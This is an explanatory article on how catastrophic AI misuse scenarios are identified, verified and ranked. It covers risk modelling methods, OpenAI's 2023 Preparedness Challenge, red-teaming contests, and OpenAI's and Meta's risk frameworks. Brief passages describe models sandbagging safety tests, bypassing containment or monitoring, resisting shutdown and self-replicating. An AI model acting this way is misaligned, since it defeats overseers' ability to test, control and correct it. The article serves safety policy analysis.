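# How catastrophic AI misuse scenarios are identified, tested and ranked in preparedness planning

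## What a risk scenario is and how planners use it

Preparedness planning for catastrophic AI misuse means identifying the large harms people might cause with artificial intelligence and deciding which deserve safeguards first. These harms include biological and chemical attacks, and cyberattacks on essential services. AI companies do this planning before they release a model, governments do it as part of national emergency planning, and research groups contribute surveys, forecasts and experiments.

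Most of these harms have never happened, so a planner can't estimate the likelihood of an AI-assisted epidemic by counting past cases, as an insurer can with car crashes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI systems. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. Because direct evidence is scarce, planners describe the event as a chain of steps. Nobody will stage the whole attack to test it, but researchers can study some of the steps separately, and some have happened before in other settings.

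Planners generate, verify and rank scenarios, and each task calls for different evidence. Generating scenarios means finding out what might happen, so breadth matters more than proof. Verifying means checking whether a given chain of events could happen at all. A scenario that passes a stated test of this kind, such as having an identifiable causal pathway, is plausible but not necessarily likely. Ranking means deciding which of the remaining scenarios should get money and attention first. Planners use open calls for ideas mostly to generate scenarios, laboratory trials to verify them, and expert surveys to rank them. A good result on one task is weak evidence on the others. Every scenario on a long list may be impossible, and a well-verified scenario may be too unlikely or cause too little harm to rank first.

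### The basic terms

Suppose an earth dam stands above a town. The *hazard* is the water behind it, which is a source of danger even if nothing ever goes wrong. A *risk scenario* describes a chain of events that leads from the hazard to a specific harm. For example, heavy rain falls for a week, a spillway gate jams, water runs over the crest and cuts through the earth, and the flood drowns 500 people. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separated hazard from risk using the example of an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

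A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, against what target, by what route and with what capability. A threat model for the dam might describe a dismissed engineer who wants to flood the town and still knows how to work the gates. The rain scenario has no threat model because it has no attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates "threat modeling" from the wider "risk modeling" because some AI risks also involve no clear threat actor.

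A *forecast* is a probability for a stated outcome by a stated date, such as a 2% chance that the dam fails before 2036. A forecast doesn't have to explain how the dam would fail, and even a very detailed scenario may not include a probability.

The remaining terms describe how something new changes a risk. Suppose the dam's owner wants to install remote controls for the gates. Without them, someone tries to sabotage the dam about once in 100 years and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the *baseline* risk of sabotage is 1 in 1,000 a year. With remote controls, three attempts in ten would succeed. The *uplift* is the attacker's gain, here a rise in the chance of success from 10% to 30%. The *marginal risk* is the risk with the new system minus the baseline, here 3 in 1,000 minus 1 in 1,000, or 2 in 1,000 a year. If attempts came only once in 10,000 years, the uplift would be the same but the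 marginal risk would be only 2 in 100,000 a year. For AI misuse, the AI system takes the place of the remote controls. An experiment can measure uplift, but calculating marginal risk also requires estimating how many people would try.

Uplift can be measured against different baselines. Murray and colleagues use an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, defines one tier of biological and chemical risk by comparison with the tools available in 2021. A model might help an attacker much more than those tools did but hardly more than a rival's current model, so an uplift figure means little unless its baseline is known.

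### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites this definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* for the practice of computing the probability and consequences of each failure scenario.

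Probability here means a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick reserved the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, and used frequency only to calibrate belief. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probability rather than an objection to it.

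They also responded to critics of reactor studies, who argued that because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. They replied that the same gap affects every alternative to building the reactor, so it is not by itself a reason to choose one option over another. They added that analysts can include an "other" category for everything they have missed and ask what probability the evidence supports for it, given that nothing in that category has happened yet. This is better than ignoring the problem, but for a new technology with a short history, the fact that something has not happened yet is weak evidence.

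TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the triplets alongside a more common definition, which multiplies probability by consequences to get an expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Some invented figures for another river illustrate the difference.

| Event | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
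|---|---|---|---|
| A farm dam fails | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| A dam above a town fails | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A chain of dams fails together | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |

The farm dam ranks first by likelihood, followed by the town dam and then the chain. Ranking by worst outcome reverses that order. Ranking by expected harm puts the town dam first, then the chain, then the farm dam. All three orders are reasonable. An ambulance service that staffs for ordinary years has reason to rank by likelihood, and an agency that must be able to cope with the worst flood has reason to rank by worst outcome.

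Expected harm seems a natural compromise, but it depends on the probability, which is the number planners know least well. If the true chance of the chain failure were 3 in 10,000, its expected deaths would rise to 15 a year and it would rank first. Kaplan and Garrick instead kept the whole curve, which gives the probability of harm at least as bad as each level of damage. If the three events are mutually exclusive, the chance in any year is 11.01% for 10 or more deaths, 1.01% for 1,000 or more, and 0.01% for 50,000. Someone still has to judge how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer made that judgement openly in 1967. He believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made his risk limit stricter for large accidents.

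### Fault trees and event trees

Where do the probabilities come from when the event has no history? Engineers build them up from smaller events that do have one.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. For water to run over the dam, there must be an extreme flood AND a gate that stays shut. The gate stays shut if it jams (a 1% chance) OR the power fails (2%), so the chance that it stays shut is about 3%. If an extreme flood comes once in 100 years, the chance of water running over the dam is about 3 in 10,000 a year.

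An event tree starts from the trigger and works forward, with a branch at each safeguard. After a flood, the first branch is whether the gate opens and the second is whether the warning siren sounds. If the flood has a 1/100 chance of happening each year, the gate fails 3% of the time (the figure from the fault tree), and the siren fails one time in ten, the probability that both fail in a flood is 1/100 × 3/100 × 1/10, or 3 in 100,000 a year. UCS's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that reactor analysts combine the two methods in the same way, using fault trees to calculate the chance that each safety component works and then using those chances at the branches of event trees. The arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. A storm that brings the flood may also cut the power, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and then 3% is far too low.

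The trees also help analysts generate scenarios. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) wrote that analysts can draw "outgoing" trees from each initiating event or "incoming" trees to each end state of interest. He also recommended a technique from Russian engineering in which analysts ask how they would make the system fail on purpose. This is similar to red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find out what a system or plan would let them do.

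Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, had good reason to want them. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the commission that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but the commission had only a poll of experts to indicate how likely such an accident was. According to Wellock, two attempts to calculate the probability in the 1960s produced very different results. One contractor had little operating data and could only set an upper limit of one major accident per 500 reactor-years. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million reactor-years to one in ten quadrillion.

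*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees. Rasmussen's team put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, whereas officials had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The team traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than to the dramatic ruptures that had worried designers.

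A review committee praised the study's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary that played down the uncertainty. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation, disavowed that summary. But the study's accident pathways proved more useful than its overall risk estimate. The accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the disavowal, involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant, according to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*.

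Reactors suit this treatment because engineers can list the parts, collect failure rates for many of them and specify most of the ways they fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI meets these conditions poorly. It works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error in its output. Misuse also involves an adversary, who can look for another route when one is closed. Reactor engineers also worried about failures they had not imagined, so the difference is one of degree, but a tree for AI misuse is likely to have more missing branches and less certain estimates. One adaptation that Jackson and colleagues describe uses banded risk levels instead of point probabilities and has assessors write down the assumptions behind each band.

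Many of the less certain estimates come from specialists, often through the Delphi method. Participants answer a set of questions separately and give their reasons. The organisers then show them each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and everyone may revise before the next round. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They give two reasons for using the method. Anonymity reduces the influence of conformity and status, and repeated rounds resolve disagreements that arose only because people had read a definition differently. The results are still informed beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues state that their averages are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Kaplan held that an analyst should ask experts for their evidence, never their opinion, and then derive the probability from the pooled evidence.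 That is sound advice where evidence is plentiful, but evidence on AI misuse is often limited, so planners have to rely more on expert opinion.

### How large a harm counts

Planners must also decide how bad an outcome has to be to include it in the exercise, and they have not agreed on a figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, defines "catastrophic risk" (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill specifies that the harm must arise from a single incident. Saeri and colleagues give a figure of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the people now alive, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest.

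| Programme | Human harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 800 million deaths | — |

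The lowest and highest death thresholds differ by a factor of 16 million. An attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but would fall far below the thresholds in the other three programmes. OpenAI sets a lower threshold than the Delphi study for deaths but a higher one for money, so the programmes can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict. The Delphi study pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death, while SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent. Their rubric also includes civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, for which it gives no number.

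A single company can use two thresholds at once. OpenAI's governance framework adopts the legal figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion, but notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its threshold, the higher of the two, may change. Probabilities based on different thresholds are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues cite their more lenient definition when explaining why forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of AI catastrophe than their panel did.

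## OpenAI's public call for misuse scenarios, 2023

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category reserves some probability for scenarios that analysts have missed, but it doesn't help planners find them. In October 2023 OpenAI asked the public to suggest such scenarios. It had just formed a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to assess and forecast catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT creators OpenAI form 'Preparedness' group to get ready for 'catastrophe'*, reported the team's launch on 27 October. The team started with four categories of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. When it launched the team, OpenAI also opened the AI Preparedness Challenge to find "less obvious areas of concern".

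OpenAI offered $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of its models through its programming interface, to each of up to ten entries. The company promised to publish novel ideas and entries. It also said it would look for recruits among the top contenders, so some entrants were probably hoping to be hired as well as to warn of a risk.

OpenAI accepted entries until 31 December 2023. It asked entrants to imagine themselves as a malicious actor with unrestricted access to four of its models: Whisper (speech transcription), Voice (speech generation), GPT-4V (text and images) and DALL·E 3 (image generation). They gave one answer of at most 20 words and another of at most 100, and linked to a PDF of no more than three pages. They then imagined that they had joined the Preparedness team, and wrote two more answers of up to 300 and 150 words. OpenAI also asked for a plan to measure the scenario's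 "true feasibility and potential severity" ethically and legally, according to a commenter who quoted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by leopold, an OpenAI employee.

OpenAI named four existing models, which kept entrants close to what AI could do in 2023. This also excluded misuse that only a stronger model would make possible, although OpenAI had set up the team largely with stronger models in mind.

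### Unique but probable

OpenAI asked for the "most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". The demands for uniqueness and probability conflict. An attack is often probable because it follows a route already known to work, and a safety team is likely to have considered that route. Schneier (2009) argued in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* that people asked to list terrorist threats name the significant ones first and, if pressed for more, soon reach the improbable ones.

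To see how strong the effect can be, suppose there are 100 possible misuse scenarios, of which 20 are probable. A company's specialists have already thought of 18 of the probable ones and 10 of the 80 improbable ones. Of the 72 scenarios that would be new to them, only 2 are probable. A scenario picked at random from all 100 has a 20% chance of being probable, but one picked from the new ones has less than a 3% chance. The company wants to find the 2 probable new scenarios, but even judges who rejected nine in ten of the 70 improbable ones would let 7 through.

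The wording also left entrants to interpret key terms. OpenAI gave no figure for "probable", and a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year could deserve attention although nobody would call it probable. OpenAI also gave no figure for "potentially catastrophic", whereas its 2025 definition of severe harm set a deliberately high bar. After the Challenge closed, the company described its aim as finding risks that were unique but still plausible. Plausibility is a weaker condition than probability and is easier to show in a three-page entry.

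### What OpenAI published

OpenAI reported the results in an undated update to the launch announcement. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and chose ten winners. It named nine of them and gave a one-line title for each entry, but not its text. The titles cover subjects such as financial crises, private information, medical care, aviation and cyberattacks.

Staff graded the entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. Probability was not a listed criterion, although graders may have counted it under technical rigour. The best entries included proofs of concept (small demonstrations that an idea works) and explained what AI added compared with an approach that didn't use it. That explanation is an informal case for uplift, and rewarding it makes sense because many frightening scenarios would be just as easy with older tools.

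Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, including online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. OpenAI had already put persuasion on its own list of risks in October. The entrants' agreement might reflect a real danger or just that year's news, and a count of entries can't distinguish between the two. None of the nine published titles mentions radicalisation, polarisation or political influence, which suggests that the graders took uniqueness seriously.

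An earlier OpenAI contest had a similar result. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes how the company offered $20,000 in API credits to people who found safety failures in ChatGPT. The contest drew more than 1,500 submissions. OpenAI noted that they seemed to add little to what its internal testers had already found, but it did learn which routes of attack people tried most often.

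OpenAI said that the Challenge had helped "surface new types of risk", which would improve its testing and safeguards, and that studies of AI persuasion were under way. It did not name the new types. It also described the Challenge as part of its work on "unknown unknowns", a workstream in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, issued on 18 December (OpenAI, 2023). That version required the Preparedness team to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk and make the case for tracking them. The framework's four tracked categories closely match the October list, but OpenAI issued it two weeks before the Challenge closed, so the match is not evidence of the entries' effect. No public document appears to trace a test, safeguard or policy to a particular entry. Entries may still have led to such changes, because a company has good reasons to keep those details private.

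### Movie plots and novelists

In April 2006 the security expert Bruce Schneier had asked his blog readers for something very similar, as a joke. He used the term "movie-plot threats" for fears built on very specific attack scenarios, and he thought it silly to base national security policy on them. His Movie-Plot Threat Contest invited readers to publicly post plots for the "most unlikely, yet still plausible" terrorist attack (Schneier, 2006). Entrants had to assume 20 to 30 unskilled attackers with about $500,000. The winner would receive a signed copy of one of his books and, if he could arrange it, a phone call with a film producer.

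His serious point was that security measures don't make people safer if they depend on guessing the next attack correctly. For example, he argued in a 2005 article quoted by Adweek that a government that spends billions defending subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus. He preferred spending on intelligence and investigation, which can work whatever the plot.

By the end of the month the blog post had 782 comments. Schneier (2006), in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, sorted the plots into attacks on infrastructure, attacks on spectacular targets and long low-tech campaigns, and mostly ignored a fourth group of outright film plots. He picked a winner but thought the length of the list mattered more. He thought it showed that "good terrorist ideas are a dime a dozen" and that execution is the hard part. The contest supports the first claim better than the second, because nobody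 tried to carry out any of the plots. His evidence that execution is hard was the rarity of real attacks. The contest became an annual event, and Boing Boing's *Movie-plot terrorist threat semifinalists* (2010) covered its fifth year.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official commission of inquiry blamed a "failure of imagination", and the US Department of Homeland Security brought in outsiders to imagine possible attacks. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog summary of a 2004 Washington Post article, describes the department's Analytic Red Cell office. The office gathered about 20 people for a day, including philosophers, programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer, and split them into groups to work on questions such as how a terrorist would target a summit. Intelligence analysts then compared the groups' reports with threat information. Most of the reports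 carried a note that they were meant to provoke thought.

The novelist Brad Meltzer described his own session to Marisa Katz for The New Republic's *Novel Approach*. His team included a chemist, a psychologist and a Secret Service officer. Meltzer offered the craziest ideas he could think of, and the specialists corrected them on the spot. The US Army ran a similar exercise with Hollywood screenwriters and directors at the University of Southern California, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Writers Write's *Science Fiction Writers Help Out Homeland Security Department* (2007) reports that members of Sigma, a group of science-fiction writers who advise officials, attended a Homeland Security conference that year. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008) describes one of Sigma's ideas, a field covering all of Iraq in which only American explosives would work.

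It is hard to know what these sessions achieved, because the reports went to analysts and Sigma's members may not discuss their government work. Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) cites an interview in which Brad Thor, another thriller writer in the Red Cell, called it "easily the most aggressive, forward-thinking program" of its kind he had seen in the federal government, though a participant's enthusiasm is weak evidence of results. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman told Katz that he turned down such invitations because the people involved usually had overactive imaginations. Steve Simon, a former National Security Council official, compared the exercises to Rorschach tests, in which people project their own fears onto a blot.

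Critics also disputed the diagnosis behind the sessions. Schneier blamed the 2001 attacks mainly on poor coordination and control within the FBI, and some luck on the attackers' part. Katz cited a former head of the CIA's bin Laden unit, who wrote that intelligence officers had spent most of a decade gathering warnings. If they were right, the government needed to act on what it already knew, and more scenarios would not have helped much.

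### Arguments over open calls

The best reason to ask the public for misuse scenarios is that a team of specialists shares training and assumptions, and so may share blind spots. OpenAI has hired outside testers since 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), but it can only choose people it has thought of. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public red-teaming as a complement to expert work because it widens the range of risks that testers examine. It also suggests hybrid exercises in which experts and the public learn from each other.

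How much variety an open call brings in depends on who enters and who wins. At least one winner of the Challenge, Chris Cundy, was hardly an outsider. His profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI lists a Stanford doctorate in computer science. The Challenge graded entries for technical rigour and rewarded proofs of concept, which probably favoured people with similar training.

Judges may also favour vivid entries. Schneier noticed that the best plots in his contest drew directly on public fears. Some organisers want vivid entries. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes a contest in which the research group Palisade sought examples of AI systems misbehaving on their own. The first criterion was "viral potential", because the organisers wanted to raise awareness, though they also required that the behaviour fit current or soon-possible AI capabilities. OpenAI had no criterion for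 shareability, but judging entries on uniqueness and scale of damage can also favour vivid ones when likelihood is not scored separately.

Another objection is that a written entry doesn't test whether the attack would work. Proofs of concept partly answer this, though demonstrating one step leaves the others untested. Expert screening also helps, since Meltzer's specialists could reject a bad idea within seconds, which no reader of a blog contest could do reliably. But screening brings back some of the blind spots that the open call was meant to avoid, because experts who have overlooked a risk may also dismiss it when an outsider suggests it. A fairer procedure would have reviewers name the step they think would fail, so that someone can check it. Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* proposes a structured way to assess the likelihood of malicious AI use, partly because it is often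 unclear whether people are misjudging that likelihood.

The most serious objection is that a good entry could help an attacker. In a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without details. Bostrom added that drawing attention to information can raise the risk even if it is already public. An attacker has a huge number of possible methods to choose from, and learning which ones worry experts narrows the search.

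Readers accused Schneier of giving terrorists ideas. He replied, in *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, that anyone can think of a way to cause terror. That is a fair answer about ideas in general, but Bostrom's point about attention still applies. If ideas are plentiful, the hard part for attackers is choosing among them, and a shortlist that experts have graded for rigour and damage helps them choose. Schneier's reply also assumes that attacks will stay hard to carry out, and AI might make them easier. OpenAI's 2023 framework reflects this concern. It left the discovery of software vulnerabilities out of its lowest cyber risk level on the grounds that the harm lies more in building and using an attack.

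In 2007 a writer on a New York Times blog, quoted by Schneier, made a case for publishing such ideas when inviting readers to post terrorist plots, reasoning that more opponents of terrorism than terrorists would read them. But one capable attacker could do more harm than many well-meaning readers could prevent, and defenders can receive the same ideas privately. Private submission may also bring in better ideas. Schneier received emails from people who thought their ideas were too terrifying to post, though some wouldn't tell him either.

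OpenAI took entries through a form and published only their titles, which revealed much less than the full entries would have. It could not stop entrants from publishing their own work, and oscaem posted an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *preparedness-challenge*. It is easier to run this kind of exercise openly when the stakes are low. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot in late 2024 that any adult resident could join, in which testers tried to get AI systems to produce bad meal advice, faulty travel plans and film spoilers.

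Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the winning ideas were new or feasible, but organisers could still publish how they used the entries. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Redteaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety*, which discusses a later OpenAI contest, calls for an account of which risks the company chose to address, why it chose them, and whether the findings led to meaningful changes. OpenAI could have given much of that information about the 2023 Challenge without releasing any entries.

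## How OpenAI and Meta decide which risks to track

OpenAI has published more about how it chooses risks than about how it used the Challenge entries. For each risk it chooses to track, OpenAI tests new models for the relevant abilities and requires safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. For other risks, it relies on measures such as usage rules, research and monitoring after release.

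### OpenAI's first list

The December 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included AI systems' ability to copy or improve themselves. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would further develop only models that scored high or below.

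OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It divided them this way mostly for practical reasons. Separate categories let the company use specialists in each field, test for the worst case in each, and apply safeguards without disrupting everything else. These are good reasons for organising the list, but they don't explain how OpenAI chose which risks to include. OpenAI conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and its workstream on "unknown unknowns" was meant to find missing risks, partly by monitoring actual misuse.

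### The five tests

OpenAI introduced specific criteria in the second version, dated 15 April 2025. It now tracks a capability of frontier AI (the most advanced models) only if that capability creates a risk that meets all five criteria.

| Test | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Analysts can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm in the capability area, and frontier AI enables it |
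| Measurable | OpenAI can construct or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | The capability area includes a plausible threat model that would create severe harm |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) are not enough for the attacker in question to cause the outcome on the same scale and at the same cost |
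| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because there is no feasible remedy |

The tests cover two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what can happen and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. A risk with a clear pathway and a one-in-a-million chance of happening could pass all five tests. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough for a particular release. Waiting makes some sense because likelihood is so uncertain, but the resulting list doesn't rank risks by how likely they are.

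OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, but it doesn't name a single body that applies the tests. The main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group approves the threat model for each tracked category and makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions and can do so without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the full board can reverse them. OpenAI published a short explanation of its main changes to the list, but no test-by-test assessment that an outsider could check.

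A capability that passes all five tests becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category. At the High threshold, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, a model creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

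A Research Category covers a capability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet all the tests. OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on ways to measure the capability and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Some of these capabilities matter mainly because they could undermine other safeguards. A model that sandbags, for example, performs differently in a safety test than in real use, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

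### How OpenAI applied the tests

OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities on the tracked list. At the High threshold, it is concerned that a model could help people with only basic technical training create known threats, making attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent. At the Critical threshold, it warns of a novel threat that could kill millions, with few safeguards available to society. OpenAI could also measure progress using evaluations written by specialists. It prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This saves effort, but OpenAI could miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry alone.

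OpenAI also kept cybersecurity among the risks it tracks, reasoning that automation could remove the bottlenecks that limit attacks today and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It added that a model able to act autonomously and bypass OpenAI's containment or monitoring could leave the company unable to track any of the other risks.

OpenAI split up its model autonomy category and made AI self-improvement a category of its own. It called self-improvement a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" because AI capabilities might accelerate rapidly in a way that is hard to track. It also uses different evaluations for self-improvement than for other kinds of autonomy. OpenAI moved the rest of the old category, including the ability to replicate and resist shutdown, to research because the threat models were not mature enough.

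Of the three tracked categories, self-improvement fits the severity test least well. Faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself, and OpenAI described the possible consequences as severe but hard to predict. It argued that new dangers could emerge faster than people could identify and control them. This argument is serious but less specific than the account of a novice making a known weapon.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list. It noted that basic information on nuclear weapon design is public, but making a working weapon takes substantial, classified expertise. Builders also face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is largely a failure to meet the measurability test. It still trains its models to refuse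 high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, although most Challenge entrants had emphasised it. In 2023 the company had said that a model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it said that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It cited its definition of severe harm but didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what replaced tracking: rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

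*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release and would instead look for violations once people were using them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation thought the change reasonable, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a weapons attack or cyberattack.

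### Meta's outcome-led method

OpenAI credits Meta's framework of February 2025 as a partial source of its tests. Meta (2025) used four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last two closely match OpenAI's versions, although Meta gave no baseline year for "net new". Meta had no separate test for measurability, but its definition of "plausible" required at least one threat scenario that its staff could simulate. OpenAI can therefore treat a nuclear risk as plausible but not yet measurable, while Meta would not count a risk as plausible if nobody could simulate it.

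OpenAI starts with a capability and considers what harm it might enable, while Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works back to its possible causes. The first version of Meta's framework covered outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, including the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network.

Meta maps the causal pathways that could lead to each outcome. It holds workshops with its own staff and, where relevant, outside experts to look for further outcomes and scenarios. The resulting threat scenarios describe how different actors, skilled or unskilled, state or non-state, might use a model. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need in each scenario and tests for them. If the model has them all and performs well enough, Meta runs further tests to see whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario.

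Each of Meta's scenarios covers only an essential part of the pathway. If a model can't enable that part, the pathway fails and there is no need to test the rest. If a model uniquely enables the scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for remaining barriers. If it finds some, it writes new scenarios and repeats the assessment. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate safeguards.

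This saves a lot of testing, but a negative result is reassuring only if every route requires that part. Otherwise, someone who can't complete the part may find a way around it. A negative result shows that a model doesn't enable one pathway, and workshop participants have to judge whether there are others.

Meta gave a lower risk grade to models that provided significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. It would not release these models until safeguards had reduced the risk. It acknowledged that evaluation methods were too weak to measure uplift definitively, so senior managers made the final assessment with expert advice.

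Meta gave two main reasons for starting with outcomes. Capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to prevent tend to stay the same. Meta also said this approach lets it concentrate on the most urgent dangers and avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it has an ability with harmful uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry publication, gives some support to this view, warning that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after release.

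Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the words "uniquely enable" as unclear and objected that the framework covered only misuse by people. If two companies' models could each enable a scenario, it is not obvious that either does so uniquely. On a strict reading, a dangerous model would be acceptable if another model could already enable the same scenario.

### The versions in force in December 2026

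On 8 April 2026, Meta announced the second version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", so it covers models that help an attacker even when other tools would help too. It also adds loss of control, meaning harm from AI systems that people can no longer direct, to the two original risk areas.

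The second version, which appears to be the one in force, keeps the outcome-led method and the workshops. Meta now also names outcomes that may be catastrophic but need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, much as OpenAI does with its Research Categories. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk decide which risk threshold a model has reached. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* applies the new wording, under which a model reaches "high risk" when its capabilities could substantially contribute to any threat scenario.

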